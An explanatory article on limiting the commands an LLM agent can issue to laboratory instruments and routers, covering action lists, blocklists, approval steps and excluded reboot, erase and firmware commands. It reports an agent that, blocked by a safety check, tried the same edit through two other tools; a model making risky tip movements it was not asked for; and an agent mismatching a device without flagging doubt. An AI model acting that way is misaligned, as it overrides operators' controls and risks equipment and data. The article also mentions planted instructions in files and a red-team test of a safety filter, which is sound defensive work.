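# Restricting which commands an LLM agent may issue to physical equipment

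## How a language model comes to operate a machine

An LLM agent is a large language model that works towards a goal by calling software functions, reading the results and choosing the next call. Most agents work on code, documents and web pages, but some now operate physical equipment, including X-ray microscopes, ion traps and coating machines. Almost any such machine accepts commands that can stop it, damage it or erase its recorded data, so whoever connects an agent to one must decide which of the machine's functions the agent may use. Restricting an agent's commands means making that decision in advance and enforcing it in software or hardware, without relying on the model to follow it.

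A language model only produces text. *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* (Kitchin, 2025) explains how that text turns into action. A programmer writes ordinary functions and describes them to the model. The model picks the function that fits the user's request and returns its name and arguments as a small data structure. A program then runs the function and passes the result back to the model, which uses it in its next reply. Kitchin's example is Claude-Light, a teaching instrument with a coloured lamp whose red, green and blue channels each take a value between 0 and 1, and a sensor that returns ten light readings. A wrong call to Claude-Light wastes only a second or two, but the same arrangement can also tilt a stage inside an electron microscope.

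A *tool* is a function that the agent's software offers to the model. It has a name, a description and typed arguments, meaning that each argument must be of a specified type, such as a number or text. A *command* is an instruction that the device itself accepts, and one tool may send dozens of them.

### One request, step by step

The Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, already runs agents on some of its microscopes. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts of such a system fit together. Suppose a scientist at one of these microscopes asks for an image of the upper left corner of the sample.

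The scientist's sentence goes first to the agent software, or harness, which runs the model in a loop, keeps the record of the conversation and carries messages to and from the model. The harness sends the model the sentence along with a list of available tools. It gets this list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness sends a `tools/list` request to a tool server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool takes. The list may depend on the credentials sent with the request, so two agents can receive different lists from the same server.

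The model now writes a reply that names a tool, such as `aps2idd.acquire_image`, and gives values for the position and the scan step. The instrument has not moved yet. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the model chooses the tool, though the official MCP site recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call. If nobody refuses, the agent software forwards the request to the tool server, the program that contains the code for communicating with the instrument. The specification requires the server to validate every input. If the position is out of range, the server returns an error that explains the problem, and the model can try again with a better value. If the model has named a tool that does not exist, the request fails with a different kind of error, from which models are less likely to recover.

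Once the request passes, the server breaks it into steps. Taking an image requires moving motors, working a shutter and collecting detector data repeatedly across the sample. Du and colleagues recommend keeping this sequence inside the tool, arguing that an agent with a great many low-level functions behaves less predictably and performs worse. The server hands the steps to the control system, the software that already runs the instrument for its human users. To move the stage, the control system writes the new position to a motor controller. The controller's firmware, the stored software that runs a device's basic functions, converts the position into electrical pulses that move the stage.

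An interlock, a mechanism in the equipment or its controller, may still block a dangerous action no matter who requests it. For example, an interlock can keep the shutter closed while somebody is inside the X-ray enclosure.

The tool server then renders the detector's data as a picture, and the agent software passes the picture to the model, which either requests another scan or reports to the scientist. A lost connection needs more care here than on a website. If the connection drops after a command is sent, the software cannot determine whether the machine carried it out, and sending it again may do harm. The control software for the coating machine in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) therefore never repeats a state-changing command after a lost connection, because doing so could toggle a valve twice.

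Some agents write their own routines. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent at Duke University that writes Python programs for an ion trap, which holds charged atoms in place with electric fields. The agent submits each program through an MCP tool. Before the program goes to ARTIQ, the experiment's control system, a filter runs it in simulation and compares every hardware operation with preset limits. The tool's function is to run a program, so its name doesn't indicate what the trap will do. Similarly, one of the coating machine's seventeen tools sends direct commands to valves, pumps and power supplies. The number of tools on a server is therefore a poor measure of what an agent can do with it.

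An agent can also bypass its tools by writing code that controls the equipment directly. On the bench for wireless devices in *LoopHIL* (2026), the agent may write Python scripts to analyse saved files, but they run in a sandbox with no access to USB, serial ports or the network, so the agent still has to use a tool for every action on a device.

### The interfaces behind the tool server

Many bench instruments, such as oscilloscopes and power supplies, take commands as lines of text. The usual grammar is SCPI (Standard Commands for Programmable Instruments), which dates from 1990. The line `MEASure:VOLTage:DC?` makes a multimeter return a voltage reading, and a line without the question mark usually sets something. But a line with a question mark is not always harmless. On some equipment, `*CAL?` runs a self-calibration before it returns the result.

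Other makers supply a programming library. Dos Reis and Dravid point out in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) that most such libraries load only inside the maker's own acquisition program, so a tool server needs a bridge into that program. Some devices also have their own protocol. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT wrote control scripts for a source meter that uses a widely supported standard and for a motorised stage that does not. For the stage, the researchers had to include information from the manufacturer's documentation in the prompts.

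Large facilities often control all these devices through a common system. The Advanced Photon Source uses EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, which represents a machine as a set of process variables, each for one property such as a temperature or a current. Software can get a variable's value, put a new one, or monitor it for changes. In the EPICS documentation's fish tank example, `caget temperature:water` reads the temperature record and `caput temperature:water 21` writes 21 to it. According to the EPICS overview, an installation can have millions of process variables. The same put operation can change a trivial label or the current in a magnet, so a restriction has to be based on the variable's name. Forbidding an operation would do little more than make everything read-only.

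Factories, waterworks and large buildings rely on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that read sensors, run a stored program repeatedly, and switch pumps, valves and fans accordingly. Outside software normally reads and writes values in the controller's memory, such as a temperature setpoint. Replacing the stored program is much more serious, and many controllers have a physical key switch to control it. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook for industrial control systems, recommends leaving the key in the "Run" position except while somebody is actively programming.

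### Why an agent needs only part of the interface

Manufacturers write these interfaces for everyone who will work on a device during its life, including the people who install, calibrate, repair and update it. Tektronix's programmer manual for one group of oscilloscopes is 2,050 pages long.

A much smaller device has the same surplus of commands. *OASIS-ERIS* (Zobel, Maierhofer and Rixen, 2026) gives the complete command reference for a circuit board that records vibration. Over USB, the board accepts about two dozen SCPI commands. Some take measurements, while others reboot the board, delete stored recordings, switch its Wi-Fi on and off, or overwrite its stored hardware description. Copying a file named `firmware.bin` onto the board's drive also replaces its firmware. Over Wi-Fi, the board accepts only three commands, which return its identity, return the default sampling settings and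 take a measurement. The board is for ordinary laboratory use, but these three commands are close to what an agent would need to record vibration and do nothing else.

A trained technician can have the full set of commands without much risk because she knows whether a recording is running, whose files are on the card and what a reboot would interrupt. The interface doesn't include this information, so the agent has it only if somebody has supplied it.

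An *action list* (security engineers say allowlist) is the set of tools or commands that developers let the agent use; the system refuses everything else. A *blocklist*, or denylist, is the set of commands the system refuses; it allows the rest. The difference matters most for commands nobody anticipated. If a firmware update adds a new command, an action list keeps the agent from using it until a person has reviewed it, whereas a blocklist lets it through. Wang and colleagues use both. Their filter scans the agent's programs against a blocklist of constructs that could reach the host computer, though they acknowledge that such a scan cannot be complete. For the hardware, they use a list of permitted devices and methods with limits attached. If a program uses anything not on that list, the filter blocks the program and refers it to a human operator.

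The rule for deciding what belongs on an action list is *least privilege*, which gives each user only the access the job requires. NIST recommends it for users of industrial control systems. Du and colleagues apply it to agents, which they want facilities to treat as fallible operators. An agent would see only the tools, devices and process variables its role requires, and read and write permissions would be separate where practical.

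### Errors and what they can harm

Wang and colleagues consider an agent that is not malicious but issues unsafe commands because it has reasoned badly or been misled by something it read. Bad reasoning is the broader cause and the harder one to screen for, because the resulting command can be well formed. For example, the model may draw the wrong conclusion from an instrument reading or start a second movement before the first has finished. Du and colleagues warn that parallel tool calls can have unpredictable consequences on real instruments.

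Invented or misread parameters are easier to catch, at least when they are absurd. Dos Reis and Dravid give examples of syntactically correct calls that specify a stage tilt of 95°, a negative exposure time or a region of interest outside the image. Their server, which they have tested only against a simulator, rejects any tilt beyond 80° in either direction before the request reaches the microscope. Plausible wrong numbers are harder to catch. The coating machine's power supplies take commands such as `["SetCurrent", 250]`, which don't state a unit. A model that has misread the unit, or copied the figure from the wrong line of a recipe, may send a command that looks correct.

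Agents also read logs, error messages and files, which the language model receives as text along with its instructions. A garbled log entry can confuse the model, and anyone who can write to a file the agent reads can plant an instruction there. For this reason, Wang and colleagues designed protections that do not rely on the agent's cooperation. Du and colleagues likewise do not count a rule in the prompt as a safety boundary, because the model may misinterpret or misapply it.

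Errors that harm people are the most serious, and NIST distinguishes safety systems, which protect human life, from equipment protection systems, which protect costly machinery. Developers can keep the agent from operating the most dangerous parts. At Duke, the filter rejects any program that operates the oxygen doser, which has a high-voltage line and a gas valve, and the agent has no interface to the oven that supplies atoms to the trap.

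The hardware usually gives samples and data less protection. The server that dos Reis and Dravid built permits exposures of up to 60 seconds, and an exposure within that limit could still ruin a specimen that the electron beam damages easily. They note that range checks do not replace a model of beam damage, and they describe what their server provides as "bounded execution" rather than safety. The vibration board's delete command can erase data at once. The board also keeps its default sampling settings in permanent memory, so an agent that changes them for one measurement also changes every later measurement that relies on the defaults, without triggering an alarm. Few machines have an interlock against that sort of mistake, so the action list may be the only thing preventing it.

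A developer who connects an agent to a machine must decide what the agent can call, what to tell it about the device, and what to check when it makes a call. Handling one of these well does not make up for neglecting another. A short action list without checks still lets the agent request a 95° tilt through a permitted tool, and an agent that knows too little about the device will pick wrong values that no check can detect. Range checks also do not help with commands that take no arguments, such as the vibration board's reboot.

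## Choosing which device functions the agent may call

A developer starts an action list by writing down everything the device can do. She sorts these functions by how much harm a mistaken call could cause and how much the agent's work depends on them. She then decides whether to permit each function, permit it only with a person's approval, or exclude it. An *excluded command* is one that the device supports but the developer has deliberately kept from the agent.

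Researchers who connect agents to instruments tend to publish the final tool list without the functions they rejected. A complete example therefore has to start from a device's own command reference. The vibration recorder in *OASIS-ERIS* has few enough commands to go through in some detail.

### Listing everything the device can do

The manual is a good starting point, but its main command table may not cover every way of making the device act. The vibration board also accepts about twenty older commands so that existing programs still work. One of them, `OASIS.Reboot()`, restarts the board just as `SYST:REBOOT` does. Any current command can also be sent inside a frame, with a version marker before it and a checksum after it. A filter that refuses only lines beginning with `SYST:REBOOT` would miss both the older command and the framed version.

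Some functions, such as the board's firmware update by file copy, have no command. A program that can write to the board's drive could presumably also erase recordings there without sending the board's delete command. An inventory that covers only commands would leave this access unrestricted.

The inventory should also include effects on other equipment. Several of these boards can share a sample clock through a cable. When one board receives a command to record, it starts all the boards linked to it, and each saves files on its own card. A call that appears to affect only one recorder may therefore write files to five cards.

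### Sorting by effect, reversibility and need

For each function, the developer asks whether it reads or changes something, who (if anyone) can undo the change, and how often the agent's tasks need the function.

A command's name and punctuation don't reliably show whether it changes anything. `SYST:INFO?` prints the board's hardware description, while `SYST:INFO` followed by values overwrites it in permanent memory. `ACQ:SAMPLE?` looks like a simple query, as `*CAL?` does, but it starts a measurement and, over USB, saves the result to the card. The abort command for the coating machine in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* sounds like a simple stop, but it triggers a full protective shutdown that takes about 30 seconds, so the call returns long before the machine is safe.

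Undoing a change often requires knowing the old value, so a developer can sometimes move a function into a safer class by writing a tool that reads and saves the current setting before replacing it. This works for the board's default sampling settings, which have a matching query, but not for a deleted recording.

It also matters who can undo a change. The agent may be able to reverse it with another call, or the repair may need a person at a computer, a person beside the machine, or the manufacturer. This difference matters much more when the agent is running a long measurement alone at night than when a technician is in the room.

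The choice also depends on how much the agent's tasks need each function. Developers can exclude a dangerous function that tasks hardly ever use and lose almost nothing. The decision is harder for functions that are both dangerous and indispensable, such as lowering a microscope's tip towards a sample. Developers have to permit these and control them by other means, such as limits on speed and distance.

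A reasonable rule is to allow functions that only read data and those that make changes the task needs and the agent can reverse. The rule would require approval for changes that a task sometimes needs but that affect other people or later work. It would exclude functions that the agent has no use for or that could cause damage nobody can repair. When in doubt, it is better to exclude a function at first, because adding it later takes one edit.

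### The vibration board, command by command

Suppose an agent needs to record vibrations on a test rig, using a board connected by USB. The table shows how the rule applies to the main kinds of command. This classification is only an illustration, since the board's designers wrote their reference for human users and did not classify the commands this way. Another laboratory could reasonably classify some commands differently.

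| Command | Effect | Who can undo it | Need | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `*IDN?`, `SYST:VERS?` | Returns the board's identity or firmware version | Nothing to undo | Every session | Permit |
| `CONF:VOLT`, `CONF:OVER` | Sets the active voltage ranges or oversampling | The agent | Most recordings | Permit |
| `ACQ:SAMPLE` | Makes a recording and saves it on the card | A person, by deleting the files | Every recording | Permit |
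| `SYST:MUTE` | Silences the buzzer | The agent, with `SYST:UNMUTE` | Rare | Permit |
| `CONF:SPARAM` with values | Overwrites the stored default settings | The agent, if it read the old values first | Occasional | Permit with approval |
| `NET:WIFI OFF` | Switches off the board's Wi-Fi | Anyone connected by USB | Rare | Permit with approval |
| `SYST:INFO` with values | Overwrites the hardware description | Anyone who kept the old values | Once, at set-up | Exclude |
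| `SYST:REBOOT` | Restarts the board | Nobody, if it cuts off a recording | Rare | Exclude |
| `STOR:DELETE` | Erases a recording from the card | Nobody, unless a copy exists | Rare | Exclude |

A developer might sensibly use USB for settings and Wi-Fi for data, because the board can return a recording directly in its reply over Wi-Fi, whereas over USB the computer has to fetch the files from the drive. A model might send `NET:WIFI OFF` to tidy up after a job. This would cut its own data connection, and its next request over Wi-Fi would fail for no apparent reason. The agent could fix this over USB if it realised what had happened, but a colleague using the board wirelessly would lose contact with it.

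The board does not accept this command over Wi-Fi, so an agent with only a wireless connection can't cut itself off. Many devices lack this safeguard. If an agent disables the connection it is using, it loses control of the device, and somebody has to go to the machine in person. Commands that change a network address, a connection speed or a remote-control mode can have the same result, even if they look minor in a manual.

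Writing the device information is risky because `SYST:INFO` replaces seven fields at once, including the hardware version, the resolution of the converter that digitises the signal, and the board's name. To rename the board, an agent would have to supply the other six values correctly. If renaming were a regular task, the developer could withhold `SYST:INFO` from the agent and instead offer a tool that accepts a new name, reads the other fields and writes them back unchanged.

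Whether an agent needs to change the default settings depends on its task. When several boards record together, the board in charge sends the others the duration and sampling rate, but each uses its own stored voltage ranges and oversampling. Someone therefore has to set the defaults correctly on every board before a joint measurement. An agent that runs such measurements needs `CONF:SPARAM`, while one that uses a single board could do without it.

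A decision to allow a command on one device also doesn't justify allowing a command with the same name on another. Muting this board has little effect, although a person nearby may rely on its start-up sound. On a machine whose buzzer warns people to stand clear, the mute command should be excluded.

After sorting the functions, the developer needs to record the result. *Agentao* (2026) describes a software framework for running tool-using agents. The framework stores a read-only flag and a confirmation requirement with each tool's name, description and schema, so it can apply the developer's decision at every call without relying on the model to recall it.

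### A microscope with two classes of operation

Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and their partners sorted the functions of a much more delicate instrument, an atomic force microscope, which moves a very fine tip across a surface and measures the forces on the tip. The tip sits on a flexible strip called a cantilever, and a laser beam reflected from the strip shows how far it bends. Piezoelectric elements, which change length under voltage, make the smallest movements.

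In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) describe AILA, an agent that controls an atomic force microscope by writing and running Python code. They divided the operations in the instrument's documentation into two classes. General operations include setting the imaging parameters, controlling the tip and choosing the area to scan. Critical operations include factory calibrations, laser alignment, piezo calibration and thermal calibration, where even a minor coding error could seriously damage the microscope. Only trained people may carry these out, and the agent does not receive the documentation for them.

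The researchers chose the general class so that its operations could be combined to carry out any experiment the microscope can perform. A developer can test any action list in a similar way, by breaking the experiments a laboratory actually runs into operations and checking that no step depends on an excluded one. The list can often leave out adjustments that prepare an instrument for use, since a person can make them before the agent starts.

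The label "calibration" is not enough to decide whether an agent may call a function, though. AILA is allowed to tune the feedback gains, which set how strongly the microscope corrects the tip's height as it scans. In one demonstration it tried 15 generations of settings, with three images in each, until the forward and backward scans of a test grid matched closely. Mandal and colleagues call this calibration too, but it is part of ordinary imaging, and anyone can enter the old gains again. Laser alignment and piezo calibration, by contrast, affect the measuring system that every later image depends on.

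AILA either allows an operation or excludes it, with no class of operations that need approval. Mandal and colleagues decided against having a person review risky actions because waiting for approval would slow an instrument meant to run many experiments without supervision. That reason is fair when the excluded operations are rare, but weaker for functions that ordinary work occasionally needs. Without an approval class, a developer must either let the agent call those functions without approval or do without them.

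The division also does not stop the agent from misusing a permitted operation. In tests on the real microscope, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was told only to change the cantilever but also made potentially risky tip movements. Tip control is rightly a general operation, because no scan can happen without it. The article's safety test concerned a separate rule against installing software, which held when someone asked AILA to add Python libraries. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the division between general and critical operations works.

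### One large tool or many small commands

The developer also decides whether each tool issues a single command or carries out a whole sequence, and this changes what the list permits. If an agent has separate tools for moving a stage, opening a shutter and reading a detector, it can use them in any order. It could open the shutter and leave the beam on the sample while the model works out its next reply. A tool that takes a complete image can open the shutter at the right moment and close it afterwards every time.

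This is another reason for the single image-acquisition tool that Du and colleagues recommend. The instruments at the Advanced Photon Source already have complete procedures of this kind, called plans in Bluesky, the experiment-control software that many X-ray facilities use. Du and colleagues want the agent to normally use plans. They keep direct access to individual devices as an "escape hatch" for diagnosis and set-up, and want developers to present it to the agent as an exception.

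In Du and colleagues' example from a nanoprobe, one of the facility's X-ray microscopes, the agent has only five tools: a coarse scan, a fine scan, one that picks out features in an image, one that converts data into a picture, and one that runs Python code. Two written procedures explain how to search for a feature and how to focus the optics. The Python tool is much broader than the other four, so Du and colleagues require instrument-control scripts to go through the same access-controlled interface as the agent's other calls, with no direct connection to the control system.

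*TEM Agent* (Wall, Pattison and colleagues, 2025) describes a mix of large and small tools for an electron microscope at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The image-acquisition tool wraps about 35 lines of code that check and set the parameters, link the detector and transfer the data. Other tools make single adjustments, such as changing the focus or moving the stage. The team designed every tool so that the model would not damage the microscope even if it misused the tool. They demonstrated the system in cooperative sessions and did not test it against determined attempts to break it, so the safety claim rests on the design.

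The small tools were useful when a user asked the agent to keep focusing until the image's standard deviation, a rough measure of contrast, reached its highest value. The agent changed the focus and took images until the standard deviation fell, then went back one step. The microscope had a dedicated focusing tool, but nobody had written one for this request. The agent could not have improvised the method with only large tools.

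The same freedom makes an agent less predictable. When Wall and colleagues repeated a prompt, the model proposed different sequences of actions, which often became more inventive over successive attempts. This variation matters little in a search that changes only the focus, but when the order of steps protects the equipment, the developer has good reason to fix the sequence in a single tool.

The coating machine falls between these designs. Each of its 17 tools corresponds to one operation that the control program already offered, so the agent gains no new abilities. The tools have three levels of access: reading the machine's state, running recipes, and sending direct commands to devices. Each level includes the ones below it. An agent normally works by writing a recipe, which the machine can check before running. The direct command takes its arguments in different forms for different kinds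 of device, and the control program accepted one wrong form, then discarded it without recording anything. As a result, the caller treated a power supply as on when it was off. A separate tool for each kind of device would make this mistake less likely, but would lengthen the list of tools.

Developers can divide the tools among several agents, which keeps each agent's list short even when the facility offers many functions. APEXA, an agent system for analysing X-ray diffraction data at the Advanced Photon Source, splits its 60 tools among five specialist agents. A simple program sends each request to one of them, and each has only the tools for its own work. The agent that moves motors, for example, has no tool that can overwrite files.

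### Lists written by hand and lists generated by software

The earliest systems had command lists short enough to fit in a spreadsheet. Diao, Yamashita and Abe (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models and Social Media for Automation*, gave ChatGPT an editable table of eight commands for a scanning probe microscope, and a parser discarded any unsupported output. The electron microscope's agent has a longer list of the same kind and can call only the tools that someone chose to include.

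Lightfall, a control platform for X-ray instruments at synchrotrons, takes the opposite approach. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software builds the agent's core tool list when it starts. Every control panel, device and scan procedure registers its operations and their argument types with a common interface, which both the human user's screen and the agent use. When staff install a new panel, the agent can use it at once, without anyone writing a separate tool. Developers can still add tools by hand and limit them to particular instruments.

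The user's login determines which functions are available to the agent, so a staff member's agent can set devices and abort scans while an ordinary user's cannot. The operator must also confirm motor movements beyond a chosen distance and certain destructive changes to a running scan. Below the agent's tool layer, device controllers and independent safety systems protect against damage and injury by rejecting unsafe commands from people and agents alike. Pandolfi and colleagues do not consider the tool layer a primary safety mechanism.

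There is a good case for this design. A motor that can drive into a detector is dangerous whoever moves it. A limit in the motor controller protects against a tired scientist or a faulty script as well as the agent, while a hand-written tool list protects only against the agent. Maintaining that list also takes time that could be spent on the controllers.

The generated list is also much easier to keep current. Synchrotron instruments differ widely and change often, and a developer who writes tools by hand has to revise them whenever a device is added or a procedure changes. On the instrument where Lightfall has been in testing since early 2026, a scientist asked in one sentence for an automatic scan over two motor positions. The agent found the relevant service, configured it and started the scan on real hardware, without anyone having to write a tool for that request in advance. Wall and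 colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that their agent can use only the parts of the microscope they connected.

The weakness is that the agent can receive functions nobody has vetted for it. A programmer may add a button for an experienced scientist who knows when to press it, and in Lightfall the agent gets the same function as soon as the panel is installed. The user's login may not block the function, because a staff member's permissions reflect what that person knows. The controllers will block a movement beyond a motor's limits, but not a valid command that overwrites a setting or spoils a day's data.

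Lightfall's agent can also add panels. In a session in May 2026, a scientist asked for a panel to move samples between two chambers, and the agent wrote one and loaded it into the running application. The agent had matched one of the requested motions to the wrong device without flagging any doubt, and the scientist corrected it. Later in the session, a safety check blocked the agent from editing a label. The agent tried to make the same edit through two other tools, but the software blocked those attempts too, and the agent stopped to ask the user. To prevent the edit, the checks had to cover all three routes. The person who requests a change from the agent can use it immediately, but it goes through ordinary code review before it reaches other users.

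Pandolfi and colleagues say they do not yet have a tested policy for when the agent may act unattended. Until one exists, the design is best suited to sessions with an attentive operator, which is how the team has mostly used it. For an agent running alone overnight, a list containing only reviewed functions is safer.

Standardising the equipment can reduce the work of hand-picking functions. Dozens of instruments at the Advanced Photon Source share a format for describing devices and plans, so a single tool server, BAIT MCP, can serve them all. Its tools are generic. One reads a device, one sets a device, one runs a plan and several list what is available. The selection therefore happens in each instrument's permissions, which determine the devices and plans each group can see. The server has no approval step, and Du and colleagues warn that hardware will move without review unless the agent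 software supplies one. A developer who has marked a function "permit with approval" must check that some part of the system requests that approval.

The two approaches can be combined. The coating machine has a fixed set of tools, but the agent gets the recipe language reference from the machine, so device names and units stay correct after an upgrade. A developer could treat the action list similarly, using software to generate the inventory and refusing every new entry until a person has sorted it. This would be fairly easy with the vibration board, since `SYST:HELP?` returns a compact list of its commands. Comparing that list before and after each firmware update would reveal a new command, but not a new effect of copying a file onto the drive.

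## Why shutdown, restart and firmware commands are left out

Developers commonly exclude commands that switch a machine off, restart it, erase its settings or replace its firmware. Everyday tasks rarely need these commands, and the harm they do often depends on what the machine is doing at the time, as with the vibration board's reboot. Many of them also break the agent's connection to the machine, so the agent cannot see or correct what went wrong.

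### Juniper's blocklist for routers

Juniper makes routers, which direct traffic between computer networks, and publishes an MCP server that lets an agent operate them. *Network Automation with AI and Junos MCP Server* (Ganjian, 2025) demonstrates the server in a laboratory with three routers. One of the server's tools passes commands to Junos, the routers' operating system. Ganjian's agent used this tool to read software versions, memory use and the state of routing connections, but the tool can also send a reboot command.

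Asking a person to approve each tool does not solve this problem. The editor that Ganjian used as agent software asks for permission the first time the agent calls a tool, and the user can grant it for the session or permanently. An engineer who permanently allows the command tool so that the agent can check a router's memory has also approved restarts. Removing the tool would prevent the restarts, but the agent would also lose most of its useful readings.

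Juniper's server therefore needs a restriction on individual commands, and it has one in the form of a blocklist. The server compares each command with the patterns in a text file and refuses any that match. The example file in Juniper's documentation contains five commands:

| Command | Effect on the router |
|---|---|
| `request system reboot` | Restarts the operating system |
| `request system halt` | Stops the operating system but leaves the power on |
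| `request system power-cycle` | Switches the power off and on again |
| `request system power-off` | Shuts the router down and switches it off |
| `request system zeroize` | Erases settings, logs and keys, then restarts the router in its factory state |

Juniper presents the file as an example, while skills.sh, a third-party catalogue of agent add-ons, describes the same five commands as a list that ships with the server. Commands that only display information still work.

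The list matters more when one call can reach many machines, because one mistaken reboot could then interrupt a whole network. The batch tool in Juniper's server sends commands to several routers, but it rejects a blocked command before any router receives it. *Managing Junos Devices with Context-File and JMCP Server* (Graf, 2026) describes an extended version of the server that queried 200 software routers at once from a laptop.

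A separate file blocks changes to the configuration. Its example patterns cover the administrator's password and the login details of other users. A wrong value there could lock out the people who would have to repair the router, though the router would keep running.

The example list has no pattern for installing new system software, so an engineer who wants to block that too must add one. Graf suggests that beginners go further by giving the MCP server a read-only account on the routers and perhaps removing the tool that commits configuration changes.

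A third-party package for the same routers, *MCP server for junos-ops* on PyPI, does give the agent tools to install software and schedule a reboot. By default these tools only do a dry run, and the agent must set `dry_run=False` to make a real change. This default protects against a careless call, but an agent that has wrongly concluded that the router needs a restart can change the setting itself.

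### Switching equipment off

Cutting the power stops a controller at once, but the process it controls may continue. Hot parts stay hot, and a chemical reaction can continue without stirring or cooling. Work in progress may also be impossible to resume. The coating machine in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* needs three to five hours to deposit a stack of several hundred layer pairs, and the thickness of each pair must stay within 1%. A power cut in the third hour would probably ruin the stack.

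Switching off a single part can be just as final. Turning off an ion trap's radio-frequency field releases all the trapped atoms. Wang and colleagues cite this as an action that a person should approve, because somebody then has to reload the trap.

Wang and colleagues withhold control of the atom oven and the gas doser from the agent, so it could not reload the trap itself. The doser lets in the oxygen that turns one calcium ion into the molecule under study. Because the doser is connected to ARTIQ, a program written by the agent could try to operate it, and the restriction depends on the filter detecting the attempt in simulation.

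The oven runs from a bench power supply on a separate serial cable, outside ARTIQ's control. This is safer than relying on the filter, which could misinterpret a program. If the laboratory later connected the power supply to the agent through the filter, a person would still have to authorise each call, because the simulation does not cover instruments outside ARTIQ.

The coating machine has a similar separation. A programmable logic controller runs its vacuum system, and the computer that executes the agent's recipes can read the state of the vacuum but cannot control it. A badly written recipe therefore cannot directly open the chamber to the air.

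If the ions escape during an unattended night run, the agent cannot use the withheld equipment to reload the trap, so the experiment stops until somebody comes in to do it.

Power-off commands also remove the means of recovery. In Ganjian's laboratory, the MCP server reaches the routers through a management network separate from the one that carries their ordinary traffic, so the agent can still investigate a router whose traffic links have failed. But a router without power cannot be reached on either network, and somebody must switch it on again in person or through a remotely controlled power outlet.

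### Restarting

A restarted device usually comes back by itself, but it loses whatever it held only in working memory, such as an unfinished measurement, a temporary setting or its place in a sequence. The physical equipment stays as it was, so the program may start from its first step with a stage half moved or a tank half full.

A controller also stops controlling while it restarts. Its outputs often go to a default state, usually off, and whether that is safe depends on what is connected to them. Off is normally safe for a heater but could be unsafe for a cooling pump. Some valves spring open when they lose power, and others spring closed. A developer can't tell any of this from the word "reboot" and has to check the wiring and ask the people who run the plant.

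At the ion trap, the tool server requires a two-step confirmation for three kinds of operation: rebooting the core device, which produces the precisely timed signals for the experiment; erasing the device's configuration; and terminating the ARTIQ master, the program that schedules experiments. Stopping the master would also disable most of the agent's tools, which work through it.

Wang and colleagues keep the two-step confirmation only as an extra precaution. The main protection is the filter in front of the tool server, which blocks any call without a valid authorisation token. For destructive operations, a person has to issue that token. The researchers attacked their own filter with 1,932 scripts and about 250 further tests, and none reached the destructive operations without an operator's token.

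A token issued by a person can allow several uses, and it remains valid across sessions until somebody revokes it. This is convenient for a routine operation on an outside instrument. For a reboot, a token that allows only one restart is safer, because a machine that the operator judged to be idle may be busy when the agent uses the token again.

Excluding restarts altogether can leave an agent unable to fix a simple fault. *LLMind 2.0* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two devices that were uploading images over Wi-Fi when a microwave oven began to interfere with their channel. One was an experimental radio that gave its agent detailed readings of the channel, which helped a coordinating model identify the interference and move the other device to a clear channel. That device's share of failed packets then fell to 6.7%, below the 20% limit. The experimental radio could not change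 channel without a reboot, so it stayed on the bad channel until the oven was off.

A reboot there would have done little more than interrupt an upload. For a device like this, a developer could offer a restart tool that first checks that no job is running and saves the current settings. On shared equipment, requiring a person's approval would also make sense, because the agent may not know who else is relying on the machine.

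### Erasing the configuration

Ordinary configuration changes are often easy to reverse. When Ganjian asked the agent to add an address to a router and then undo the change, the agent did both with the same tool, because Junos keeps earlier configurations that can be restored.

The zeroize command removes that means of recovery. According to Juniper's instructions for automating it, the command deletes the configuration, the log files, all user-created files, and the passwords and private keys stored on the router. The router then restarts in its factory state. Juniper's *Zeroizing the System* adds that the command deletes the saved earlier configurations.

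Afterwards, a person can log in only as root through the router's console port. The MCP server normally logs in over the network with a user account, which no longer exists on the router. An agent that sent the command would lock itself out, along with everyone else who works remotely.

One of the command's options also scrubs every storage device attached to the router, including removable USB drives. Some routers have two control computers so that one can take over if the other fails, and Juniper's automation module erases both by default. The module can also run on a whole group of routers.

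Juniper recommends that scripts ask a person to type "yes" before they run the command, because an accidental run could disrupt every network that depends on those routers. This advice is for ordinary automation without a language model. An agent could type "yes" itself, so the question must go to a person through a channel the agent cannot use. For routers running in FIPS mode, which follows a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, Juniper's *Understanding Zeroization to Clear System Data for FIPS Mode* restricts the command to one administrator, the Crypto Officer.

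A backup kept elsewhere would make recovery much easier, although staff would still have to replace the lost keys. But the backup has to be complete. In one of Ganjian's demonstrations, the agent saved the full configuration of all three routers to another computer. The files are listed at 128, 128 and 141 bytes, which is far too small for routers that carry several private networks. Ganjian does not comment on the sizes, and the files may have been shortened for the demonstration. Still, anyone who let an agent erase a device, relying on such a backup, could find almost nothing to restore.

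### Replacing the firmware

Installing new firmware usually erases or overwrites part of the old version. If the power fails during this step, or the file is meant for another model, the device may not start again. Some devices keep a spare copy in case this happens. Others need a technician with a programming cable or have to go back to the manufacturer.

A firmware update that installs correctly can also cause trouble, because the rest of the system relies on the device behaving as it did before. The update may change a command's unit or default value, and a limit written for the old version may then no longer protect anything.

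The coating machine shows how easily software can fail to match its description, even without an update. The agent's reference described the shutter command as taking "open" or "close", but the program that ran the recipes expected a position. The correct names for power-supply settings differed between models, and the control program silently ignored abbreviated names. The recipe checker did not check those names, so a recipe could pass and then fail when it ran.

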